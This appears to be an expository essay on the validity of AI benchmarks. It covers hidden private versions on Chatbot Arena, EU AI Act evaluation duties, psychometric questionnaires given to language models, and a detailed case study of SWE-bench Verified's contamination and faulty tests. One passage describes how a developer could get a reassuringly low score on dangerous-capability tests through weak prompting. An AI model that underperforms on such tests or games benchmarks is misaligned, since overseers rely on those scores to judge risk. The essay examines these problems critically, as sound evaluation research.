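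New votes correct for luck, but not for the advantage of a version whose style appeals to Arena's voters. That advantage is a problem if the claim is that the model is more capable, but not if the claim is that people like its answers. Meta's Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version customized to appeal to human preferences. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Willison criticized Arena's response to the paper for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best result. He pointed out that the hidden scores would help people judge how good a company is at building models.

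Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's results and Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one benchmark will improve as much on the other, so the size of the gain on Arena itself is unknown. The experiment is stronger evidence that training on material similar to a test's can raise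 the score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

Small leads on a leaderboard deserve little trust even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score always favors the lucky ones, even if each model takes the test only once. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even without correcting for hidden versions. For the other three, the size of the correction depends on how similar the versions are. Versions of one model tend to get the same items right, so testing 27 of them inflates the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would.

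### Evaluations that decide legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, evaluation results can affect which legal duties an AI company has. The Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the tools for identifying these models. It also presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the company can argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model using standardized, state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

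The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to release a model only if they judge that its risks meet them. The Code requires their evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are correct for the test setting, which a company might show with large enough samples, repeated runs and safeguards against contamination. External validity means the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

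Unlike on Chatbot Arena, a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and it can get one by using weak prompts or allowing too few attempts. The Code therefore also requires a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. A score of 10% is reassuring only if skilled testers with good tools and enough time couldn't raise it. The Code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, who have less to gain from a low score.

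### Collecting evidence about consequences

Evidence about consequences is easier to interpret if an instrument's developers say beforehand which decisions the scores should inform and what good that should do. They also need to compare outcomes with and without the scores. To find out whether value-added scores improved its staffing decisions, Houston could have introduced them first in randomly chosen schools and compared students' later progress with progress in the other schools, using a test that didn't affect anyone's job. The scores harmed some teachers, but that doesn't show that the old system was better, because principals' judgments can be biased too.

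Effects on different groups need a similar decision in advance, because one instrument can look fair by one standard and unfair by another. Take a risk score for two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 15 | 6 |

In both groups, 70% of the people rated high risk go on to reoffend, so the rating implies the same probability of reoffending in each. But among those who don't reoffend, 15 of 50 in group A (30%) were rated high risk, compared with 6 of 80 in group B (7.5%). Jacobs and Wallach describe the same conflict over COMPAS. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both. When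 the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach treat the choice between them as a question of values that the people affected should be able to discuss without following the mathematics.

Evaluators can monitor gaming by keeping a second test that carries no reward and comparing gains on the two tests. If a new model scores 12 points higher than its predecessor on a public benchmark but only 3 points higher on fresh items of the same difficulty, most of the improvement is probably specific to the benchmark. Full records of submissions also help. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

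Developers can also decide in advance when to retire an instrument. They might commit to a rule that they will stop publishing a benchmark's rankings when the gap between scores on public and fresh items exceeds five points in two successive rounds, or when repeated runs no longer separate the leading models. Without such a rule, the decision comes after companies have advertised their scores, as it did when OpenAI declared in 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

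## How do the pieces of evidence combine, and do they carry over to a new use?

A benchmark's scores can be repeatable and agree with other benchmarks, yet predict nothing outside the test. How much each kind of evidence should count depends on how the scores will be used, so no single set of weights suits every use. Suppose one medical benchmark is rated 9 out of 10 for eight kinds of evidence and 0 for predictive validity, while another is rated 7 for all nine. The first has the higher average (8 against 7), but a hospital that wants to know how patients will fare should prefer the second. Someone who only wants to know which models can answer written questions might reasonably prefer the first.

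Averaging the evidence can also count the same fault several times. Random error lowers test-retest, convergent and predictive correlations, so a noisy test would score lower on all three.

Some good properties conflict with each other. Denny Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of choosing test questions. Questions that measure one construct should correlate with one another, but questions that predict an outcome well together should overlap as little as possible, so that each adds something new. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore warns regulators against averages in which strong evidence on one point hides a serious weakness on another.

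### Messick, Kane and Borsboom

Samuel Messick called validity an "integrated evaluative judgment". An evaluator considers everything, including the consequences, and judges the whole more or less favorably instead of taking an average.

Borsboom objects that the considerations often conflict instead of adding up. Suppose a medical school selects applicants from several ethnic groups by IQ score. Even an unbiased test will generally predict job performance differently across groups if ability varies more in some than in others. To select the people it expects to be the best doctors, the school would need a different pass mark for each group, which many applicants would consider unfair. A defender of Messick could reply that a judgment doesn't have to be a sum, and that the school faces this conflict however anyone defines validity. That seems right, but Messick's definition provides no procedure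 for reaching the judgment, so two evaluators could disagree about the same evidence and be unable to identify the source of their disagreement.

Michael Kane, a measurement specialist at the Educational Testing Service, provides a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Its users set out their claim as an argument, listing every inference that leads from the test answers to the claim and the assumptions behind each inference. They then check whether the argument is complete and coherent, and whether its assumptions are plausible. A typical argument goes from the observed score to the score the subject would get on all tasks of that kind, then to a construct, and finally to a decision.

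*The End of Construct Validity* raises a problem for any account that makes validity depend on the strength of the evidence. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. On such an account, measures of phlogiston were valid in the 17th century and became invalid when the theory was refuted, although phlogiston never existed. Kane's supporters could answer that evaluators can use only the evidence they have. We can then say that the chemists' interpretation was justified at the time but false. If we say this, though, we accept that a well-supported argument is not the same as a successful measurement.

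*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Under this definition, evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid but doesn't make it valid. A correlation, however high, isn't enough. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but weighing people doesn't measure their height.

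This definition is too broad. If a benchmark's scores depend mostly on reasoning and slightly on bias, they meet the definition for both constructs. Borsboom answers in his thesis that how well a test measures something is a separate question, which studies of reliability and bias can address. That keeps the definition simple, but people who use a benchmark usually need to know how well it measures the construct. Borsboom considers socioeconomic status, a composite, to be an index that researchers construct, so he doesn't think the question of its validity arises.

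Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, points out that Borsboom describes a property of instruments, while Messick describes a property of inferences. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. For AI evaluation, Kane's approach is the most practical way to organize the evidence, and Borsboom's definition is a demanding standard for one step in the argument, the inference to a construct.

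### From 430 correct answers to a decision

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 written medical questions correctly, and a health service concludes that it should offer the model to patients for advice. The argument has five steps:

| Step | Assumption | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers to a score of 86% | The answer key is right, and other graders would give the same marks | Face validity, inter-rater reliability |
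| From these questions to all questions of the same kind | The result would hold in other runs and on other questions | Test-retest reliability, content validity |
| From the general score to medical reasoning | The model reasons and doesn't just remember answers | Content, convergent, discriminant and hypothesis validity |
| From medical reasoning to good advice | Patients give the model the facts it needs and understand its replies | Predictive validity |
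| From good advice to offering the service | Patients end up better off than they are now | Consequential validity |

The argument needs all five assumptions. If each is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five are true. If four are certain and the fifth has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 20%, and further evidence for the four can't raise it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents by modeling how validity problems compound across the stages of an automated evaluation.

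The fourth assumption failed in the British trial of chatbots as medical assistants. People who used the models did much worse than the models did alone, and agreement among a dozen medical benchmarks wouldn't make up for that failure.

Favorable results are often weaker evidence than unfavorable ones because a rival explanation predicts them too. A model that has memorized the answers will also get nearly the same score every time, and it may do well on other benchmarks it has memorized. Fresh questions of the same difficulty are a better test. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that the model reasons, and a 30-point drop on fresh questions has a 5% chance if the model reasons and a 70% chance if it has memorized the answers. The evaluator's confidence should fall to 22% if the score drops that much, but rise only to 93% if it doesn't.

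When an assumption fails, the argument fails with it, but other evidence may still support the conclusion. The health service could leave out medical reasoning and run a trial to test whether patients do better with the chatbot. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. If scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, people can use them for that purpose without agreeing on what "mathematical reasoning" is.

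### Different claims about the same score

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the benchmark measured. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct or something directly measurable, and whether the benchmark measured exactly what the claim is about.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, as their main example. If the claim is only that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these in biology, physics and chemistry, evaluators should check that the questions cover the three subjects and that the results hold in other settings, but they don't need a theory of reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues consider construct validity "trivially satisfied" in this case. However, the claim about the model still depends on a correct answer key, and the errors in FrontierMath show that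 evaluators shouldn't assume the key is correct.

To support a claim about scientific question-answering in general, evaluators need evidence that GPQA scores correlate with scores on other science exams. Salaudeen and colleagues count the human experts' scores as partial support. That seems generous, because those scores show how hard the questions are for people, not whether models that do better on GPQA also do better on other exams. For a claim about general reasoning, evaluators would also have to separate reasoning from specialist knowledge and memory, and the original GPQA paper doesn't report the correlations they would need.

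Safety claims require another kind of evidence again:

| Claim | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| The model answers 80% of these questions correctly | The answer key is right and the score is repeatable |
| The model is skilled at graduate-level science | The questions cover the field, and scores agree with other measures of scientific skill more than with tests of memory |
| The model is safe to deploy as a laboratory assistant | It rarely gives dangerous instructions in actual use, even to people who try to get them, and the remaining risk is acceptable |

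A GPQA score provides little evidence about the last claim. A model that knows more chemistry may notice more hazards, but it may also be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on the stakes as well as the wording. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable before looking at the evidence. They would accept less evidence of reasoning for a model that plays puzzle games than for one that decides which patients to treat first. For the medical model, they want independent replication.

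### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

Convergent evidence for a new reasoning benchmark is missing if nobody has compared it with an established one. A correlation of .10 between the two across 200 models, with a 95% interval from about −.04 to .24, is contrary evidence. The same correlation across ten models has an interval from about −.57 to .69, so it is much closer to no evidence than to a failed test.

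Sometimes nobody can supply the evidence yet. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to safety evaluations but leaves out criterion validity because no established gold-standard measures exist for the constructs. The claims therefore lack that support, though it would be unfair to treat the gap as a failed test. Readers could easily forget the gap if results in the other categories are good.

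Other gaps in the evidence are more suspicious. If a company could easily have published a result and had a reason to hide a bad one, the missing result is weak evidence against the claim. An obvious example is a company that tests 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes one score.

### What to do when the results are mixed

Narrowing the claim is the quickest remedy because it needs no new data. The medical benchmark could support the claim that a model names likely conditions when given a complete written case, even though patients don't benefit from using the model. The narrower claim has to appear wherever the score does, including in the benchmark's name and the company's advertising.

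Repairing the instrument makes sense when the fault is in a replaceable part, such as the answer key, the grader or the prompt. The repaired version is a new instrument, though, so its developers should repeat the checks that the repair might affect. If they replace the grader, for example, they need new evidence of inter-rater reliability, but not a new review of whether the questions cover the subject.

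If the instruments seem sound but their scores don't agree, the construct may need revision. Benchmarks labeled "bias" often rank models differently, so evaluators might do better to report several kinds of bias separately. They would then need new data to test the revised construct, as with any revised theory.

The remaining option is to abandon the use. Kane points out that abandoning a use doesn't necessarily invalidate the interpretation behind it, so the school-readiness test could still be used to identify the children who are least ready.

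Conflicts in the evidence don't always need to be resolved. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible reading of the evidence. For example, if a high score could reflect either reasoning or memory, a company that wants rough drafts for its staff to check may not need to know which.

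### When the same score means different things

Even a complete argument applies to particular subjects and conditions. A mathematics test made of long word problems may work well for native speakers but give lower scores to equally good mathematicians who are still learning the language. Measurement invariance is the absence of this problem. It holds when subjects with the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

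*P*(*X* | *θ*, group) = *P*(*X* | *θ*)

where *X* is the score and *θ* is the level of the construct. To check it, researchers often write the score on each item as

*x* = *a* + *λθ* + *e*

where *a* is the expected score at *θ* = 0, *λ* is how strongly the construct affects the item, and *e* is error. They test whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups (configural invariance), then whether *λ* is equal (metric invariance), then whether *a* is equal (scalar invariance).

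Suppose *λ* is 5 for both people and AI models, but *a* is 10 for people and 30 for models. A person and a model that both score 40 then have levels of 6 and 2, respectively. The scores can still be used to compare models with each other, but not with people. If *λ* is zero for models, their scores on the item carry no information about the construct.

Invariance doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the same thing in both groups, which is the problem in Borsboom's medical school example. Suppose two groups average 100 on an unbiased test whose random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and true scores have a standard deviation of 20 in group A and 10 in group B. Reliability is then .80 in A and .50 in B. For someone who scores 120, the best estimate of the true score is 116 in A and 110 in B, because random error accounts for more of a high score in B. A test that measures the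 same construct in people and models would still need a separate study of what it predicts for each.

### Human questionnaires given to models

Researchers have given language models many questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. The evidence for those questionnaires comes from people, and a model's answers may not relate to its behavior as people's answers do to theirs. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) collected new evidence for three of these questionnaires: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They gave each one to 13 open models five times.

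Reliability was tolerable under small changes to the prompt. When every item was reworded, most models kept their answers about as consistently as 150 Americans given the same test. The standard was lenient, because a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among the human results. Changing the colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark left at least 75% of answers unchanged for most models.

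Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers stayed the same on the racism scale, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers did on the sexism inventory. The 19% is about what choosing at random among five or six options would produce. Some of the inconsistency in all these tests is probably run-to-run variation, because the models ran at their default temperatures.

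Scores on the three questionnaires were related as theory and earlier research on people suggested. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores. But with 13 models, a correlation of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.07 to .82. All three questionnaires also rely on self-report, so a model trained to reject offensive statements could score low on both sexism and racism for that reason alone.

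Jung and colleagues compared the scores with what 12 of the models did on practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white people moving to large American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. A valid sexism score should have been higher for models that used more sexist language in their letters. Instead, the correlations for sexism and racism were moderately to strongly negative, and those for morality were weakly positive or negative. A developer who chose the model with the lowest racism score could have chosen one of the most racially biased at recommending neighborhoods.

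The study is stronger evidence against a strong positive relation than for a real negative one. It has few models and only one task for each construct, and model size could affect both the scale scores and the behavior on the tasks. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but discriminate more in their housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

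### Does the structure carry over?

Personality questionnaires offer another way to test invariance, because people's answers tend to group into five broad traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models' answers to the BFI-2, one such questionnaire, didn't form these groups. The models also tended to agree with contradictory statements. Their answers could still look internally consistent on Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability statistic, so a high alpha didn't show that the questionnaire worked.

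A tendency to agree with statements can look like a personality trait. Suppose a scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, and agreement raises the score on six and lowers it on two. A model that answers 4 to everything averages 3.5, above the midpoint of 3. If the scale had four statements of each kind, the same answers would average 3. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models and compared the results with those from large samples of people. They conclude that the models' profiles come largely from the instruments.

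*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, and reports that a single component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between models. The scores are therefore less random than they might seem, but the component may not be a human trait. A shared tendency to choose the socially desirable answer could also produce a large component.

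Models may also reproduce human patterns because they have learned how people's answers are related. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one questionnaire and asked the models to predict the students' answers on six others. The larger models reproduced the correlations between questionnaires but made them too strong, even after correction for measurement error. A model can therefore show the expected relation between two traits by imitating people, without having either trait. This weakens the convergent evidence for human tests given to models, although the study examined predictions about individuals, not differences between models.

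Some researchers use models as "digital twins" that answer on behalf of particular people. Although these twins are meant to imitate people, evidence from people doesn't automatically carry over to them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares the structure of the twins' and people's answers to a personality questionnaire. When each twin was given its person's results from experiments on reasoning biases, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b reproduced the human structure. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so only after one item was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did not reproduce it.

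Developers of tests for models can still borrow the definition of a construct such as sexism, and research on how it affects behavior, but the reliability figures, correlations and predictions have to come from testing models. Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the theory and building new tests around what models do. The change is smaller when a hospital adopts a chatbot that its developer tested elsewhere, but the hospital still can't assume that all the evidence carries over. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* would require the developer to provide evidence of the system's capabilities and limits, and the hospital to justify relying on that evidence for its own patients. The hospital could start by having its doctors grade the chatbot's replies to a random sample of those patients' questions.

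## What does the full record show for one AI benchmark, SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can repair real software. Its 500 items come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each item began as an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already solved the issue with a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, had accepted the patch. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the patch, and has to write its own patch.

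A patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the human repair, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the repair, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A model's score is the percentage of issues it solves.

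The items come from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, which had many unfair tests. In one item, the issue reported that a scikit-learn function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning that the setting would be removed, worded exactly as the maintainers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3, or any other major problem, excluded an item. This removed 68.3% of the items. The final 500 include as many of the longest tasks as possible and a random selection of the rest.

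People use the scores to support at least three claims: that a model can fix these issues, that it has general coding ability, and that it can do a software engineer's work. These claims need different evidence. If a model reproduces a patch from its training data, the patch still fixes the issue, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new issue.

### Reruns and harnesses

Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, so two single runs can differ by about 4 points through chance alone. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which is more than run noise would explain. Run noise could explain a new model's lead of a point or two, though the leading models may vary less between runs than the ones in the study, none of which averaged above 64%.

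Results on individual issues vary more. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the issues on average in one harness. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. So a claim that the model can fix an issue could mean that it sometimes does or that it nearly always does.

The choice of harness can matter far more than noise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym. SWE-bench's main leaderboard compares combinations of model and harness, while a separate "Bash Only" track compares language models. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses the 484 items that work on its own computers. It made a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

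### Agreement among the screeners

A program grades the patches, so inter-rater reliability matters mainly for the human screening. OpenAI released the developers' ratings, but its announcement gives no coefficient of agreement. Agreement can't be inferred from the share of items rejected, about 68%, because the strictest of three ratings decided whether an item was excluded. The same share could result if the three developers always agreed and each rejected about 68% of the items, or if they judged independently and each rejected about 32%.

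GPT-4o's scores suggest that the screening was too strict for many items. The model solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified set. Only 31.7% of the items passed the screening. If the 500 items in the Verified set are typical of those that passed, the passing items account for only 10.5 of the 16 points (0.317 × 33.2), and about a third of GPT-4o's successes were on items that the screeners rejected. OpenAI accepted overly strict screening to be more confident in the items it kept, but later reviewers still found many faults in them.

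### The appeal of real issues

Much of the benchmark's face validity comes from the source of its items. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page, part of a project that evaluates AI agents, calls the tasks "real-world" because they come from actual GitHub issues. This is a reasonable point in the benchmark's favor, since nobody invented the bugs for a test. But people wrote the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and a test adequate for checking one known repair may unfairly fail a different one. The record contains no systematic survey of whether programmers think the items and scores look reasonable.

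SWE-bench Verified covers a much narrower range of work than "coding ability" suggests. All the projects use Python. Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and it describes most of the tasks as simple bug fixes. The screeners estimated that 196 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can design a new system, review a colleague's code or decide what to build.

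The screening also made the items less like ordinary work. The developers marked 38.3% of the original items as too vague, and excluding them made the test fairer. But engineers often have to work out what a vague request means, and a model's score on the remaining items doesn't measure that skill.

### What the February 2026 audit found

When progress on the benchmark slowed, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

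In 49 of these problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python programs, to use type information in its diagrams. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails. In another 26, the tests also checked for behavior that wasn't requested in the issue. For example, one human patch to the mathematics library SymPy solved three issues. The model is given only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. The other seven problems had various faults.

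The 59.4% probably overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests cause failures. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If 5% of the 362 problems OpenAI didn't choose were also faulty, the total would be about 20%.

The auditors did not examine those 362 problems. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must accept at least one of its solutions, but they could also accept incomplete repairs. Such lenient tests would help a model succeed every time, which would have kept those problems out of the audit. A random sample of all 500 problems would give a better estimate of how many have tests that are too strict or too lenient.

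The faults also limit what a high score can show. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve from the issue alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score in early 2026. Some were probably just very difficult, but a model that passes many of them may have seen the answers. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

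### Skill or memory?

The record contains no study of how strongly models' scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate with their scores on other coding tests, so there is no real convergent evidence. The closest is a comparison for one model. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 similar tasks that programmers created after its release. The newer tasks may be harder, and results from one model can't show whether the two tests rank models in the same order.

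Contamination is the main rival explanation for high scores, so it is also the main question for discriminant validity. One of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved involves Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

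OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human-written patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 knew the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. The results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how many, or how much this raised the scores.

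Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect on scores by disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the fault, while keeping the same bug and the same tests. With all four changes, scores fell:

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
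| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score fell the most, partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination. New names caused most of the declines, and alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issues lowered scores by at most two points.

The disguise could also have made the tasks harder for any model. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks too, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This weakly supports their explanation, because the model solved only about 19 of those tasks. Losing the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer successes, and chance could hide a drop that small.

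Models may also do better on projects they know without remembering the answers. An engineer who knows Django finds the right file faster, and that knowledge is part of the engineer's skill. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for external files. Some of that gap could come from knowing popular projects well. The 6 to 14 points lost to the disguise therefore measure how much models benefit from familiar code, and remembered patches may account for only part of that benefit. Both familiarity and remembered patches are a problem for the claim of general coding ability, because a company's private code is unfamiliar to the model.

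### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the scores with maintainers' decisions on whether they would accept patches, a criterion much closer to real work. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed.

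They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between acceptance rates and benchmark scores from about 35 points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

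Some rejections were for untidy code or ignoring a project's conventions. These count against the claim that a model can do an engineer's work, but not against the narrowest claim, that it fixes the issues. Other rejections were more serious because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so passing the tests is imperfect evidence even that a model fixes the issues.

The maintainers rarely found the opposite error. Among 27 issues where a model's patch had failed the tests, they found only one where they would accept the patch. The two studies used different standards, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether tests would reject a working solution, while a maintainer can reject a working solution because of its style. The sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

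The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. The study is also too small to show whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as maintainers would. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, which is another reason for caution about the wider claim about an engineer's job.

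### Harder tasks and better items

If the benchmark measures skill at repairing software, models should solve fewer of the tasks that take people longer. OpenAI broke down its 2024 results by estimated time for a different reason, to check whether GPT-4o scored higher on the Verified set because the screening had selected easier tasks. If the screening had instead removed impossible tasks, scores should also rise among tasks of similar length, and they did, most clearly among those estimated to take under an hour.

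This supports the screening but is less informative about difficulty. The times are guesses by screeners who often didn't know the project, and the guesses assume a programmer who can find the solution. Only 45 tasks have an estimate of more than an hour, so a 50% success rate on them would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The record has no comparable breakdown for the leading models of 2026.

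### From safety policy to sales pitch

OpenAI created the Verified set as one of several tests of whether models can act on their own. The tests were part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. Companies then used the score in their marketing. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited the score to show their models' progress.

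OpenAI stopped reporting the score after its February audit and urged other developers to do the same. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's main results for Claude Opus 4.7 instead excluded problems that showed signs of memorization. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But researchers still use it, sometimes in a reduced form. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses 50 tasks, all from Django and Sphinx, so its results have a much larger margin of error and cover only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

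All this shows that people relied on the score, but whether relying on it helped or harmed them is largely unknown. The record contains no comparison, for example, between companies that chose a coding assistant by its score and companies that ran their own trials.

### The replacement had faults too

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, with written requirements added to each issue. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete human patch word for word.

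By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while human engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). These percentages are shares of the whole set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but they leave out any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

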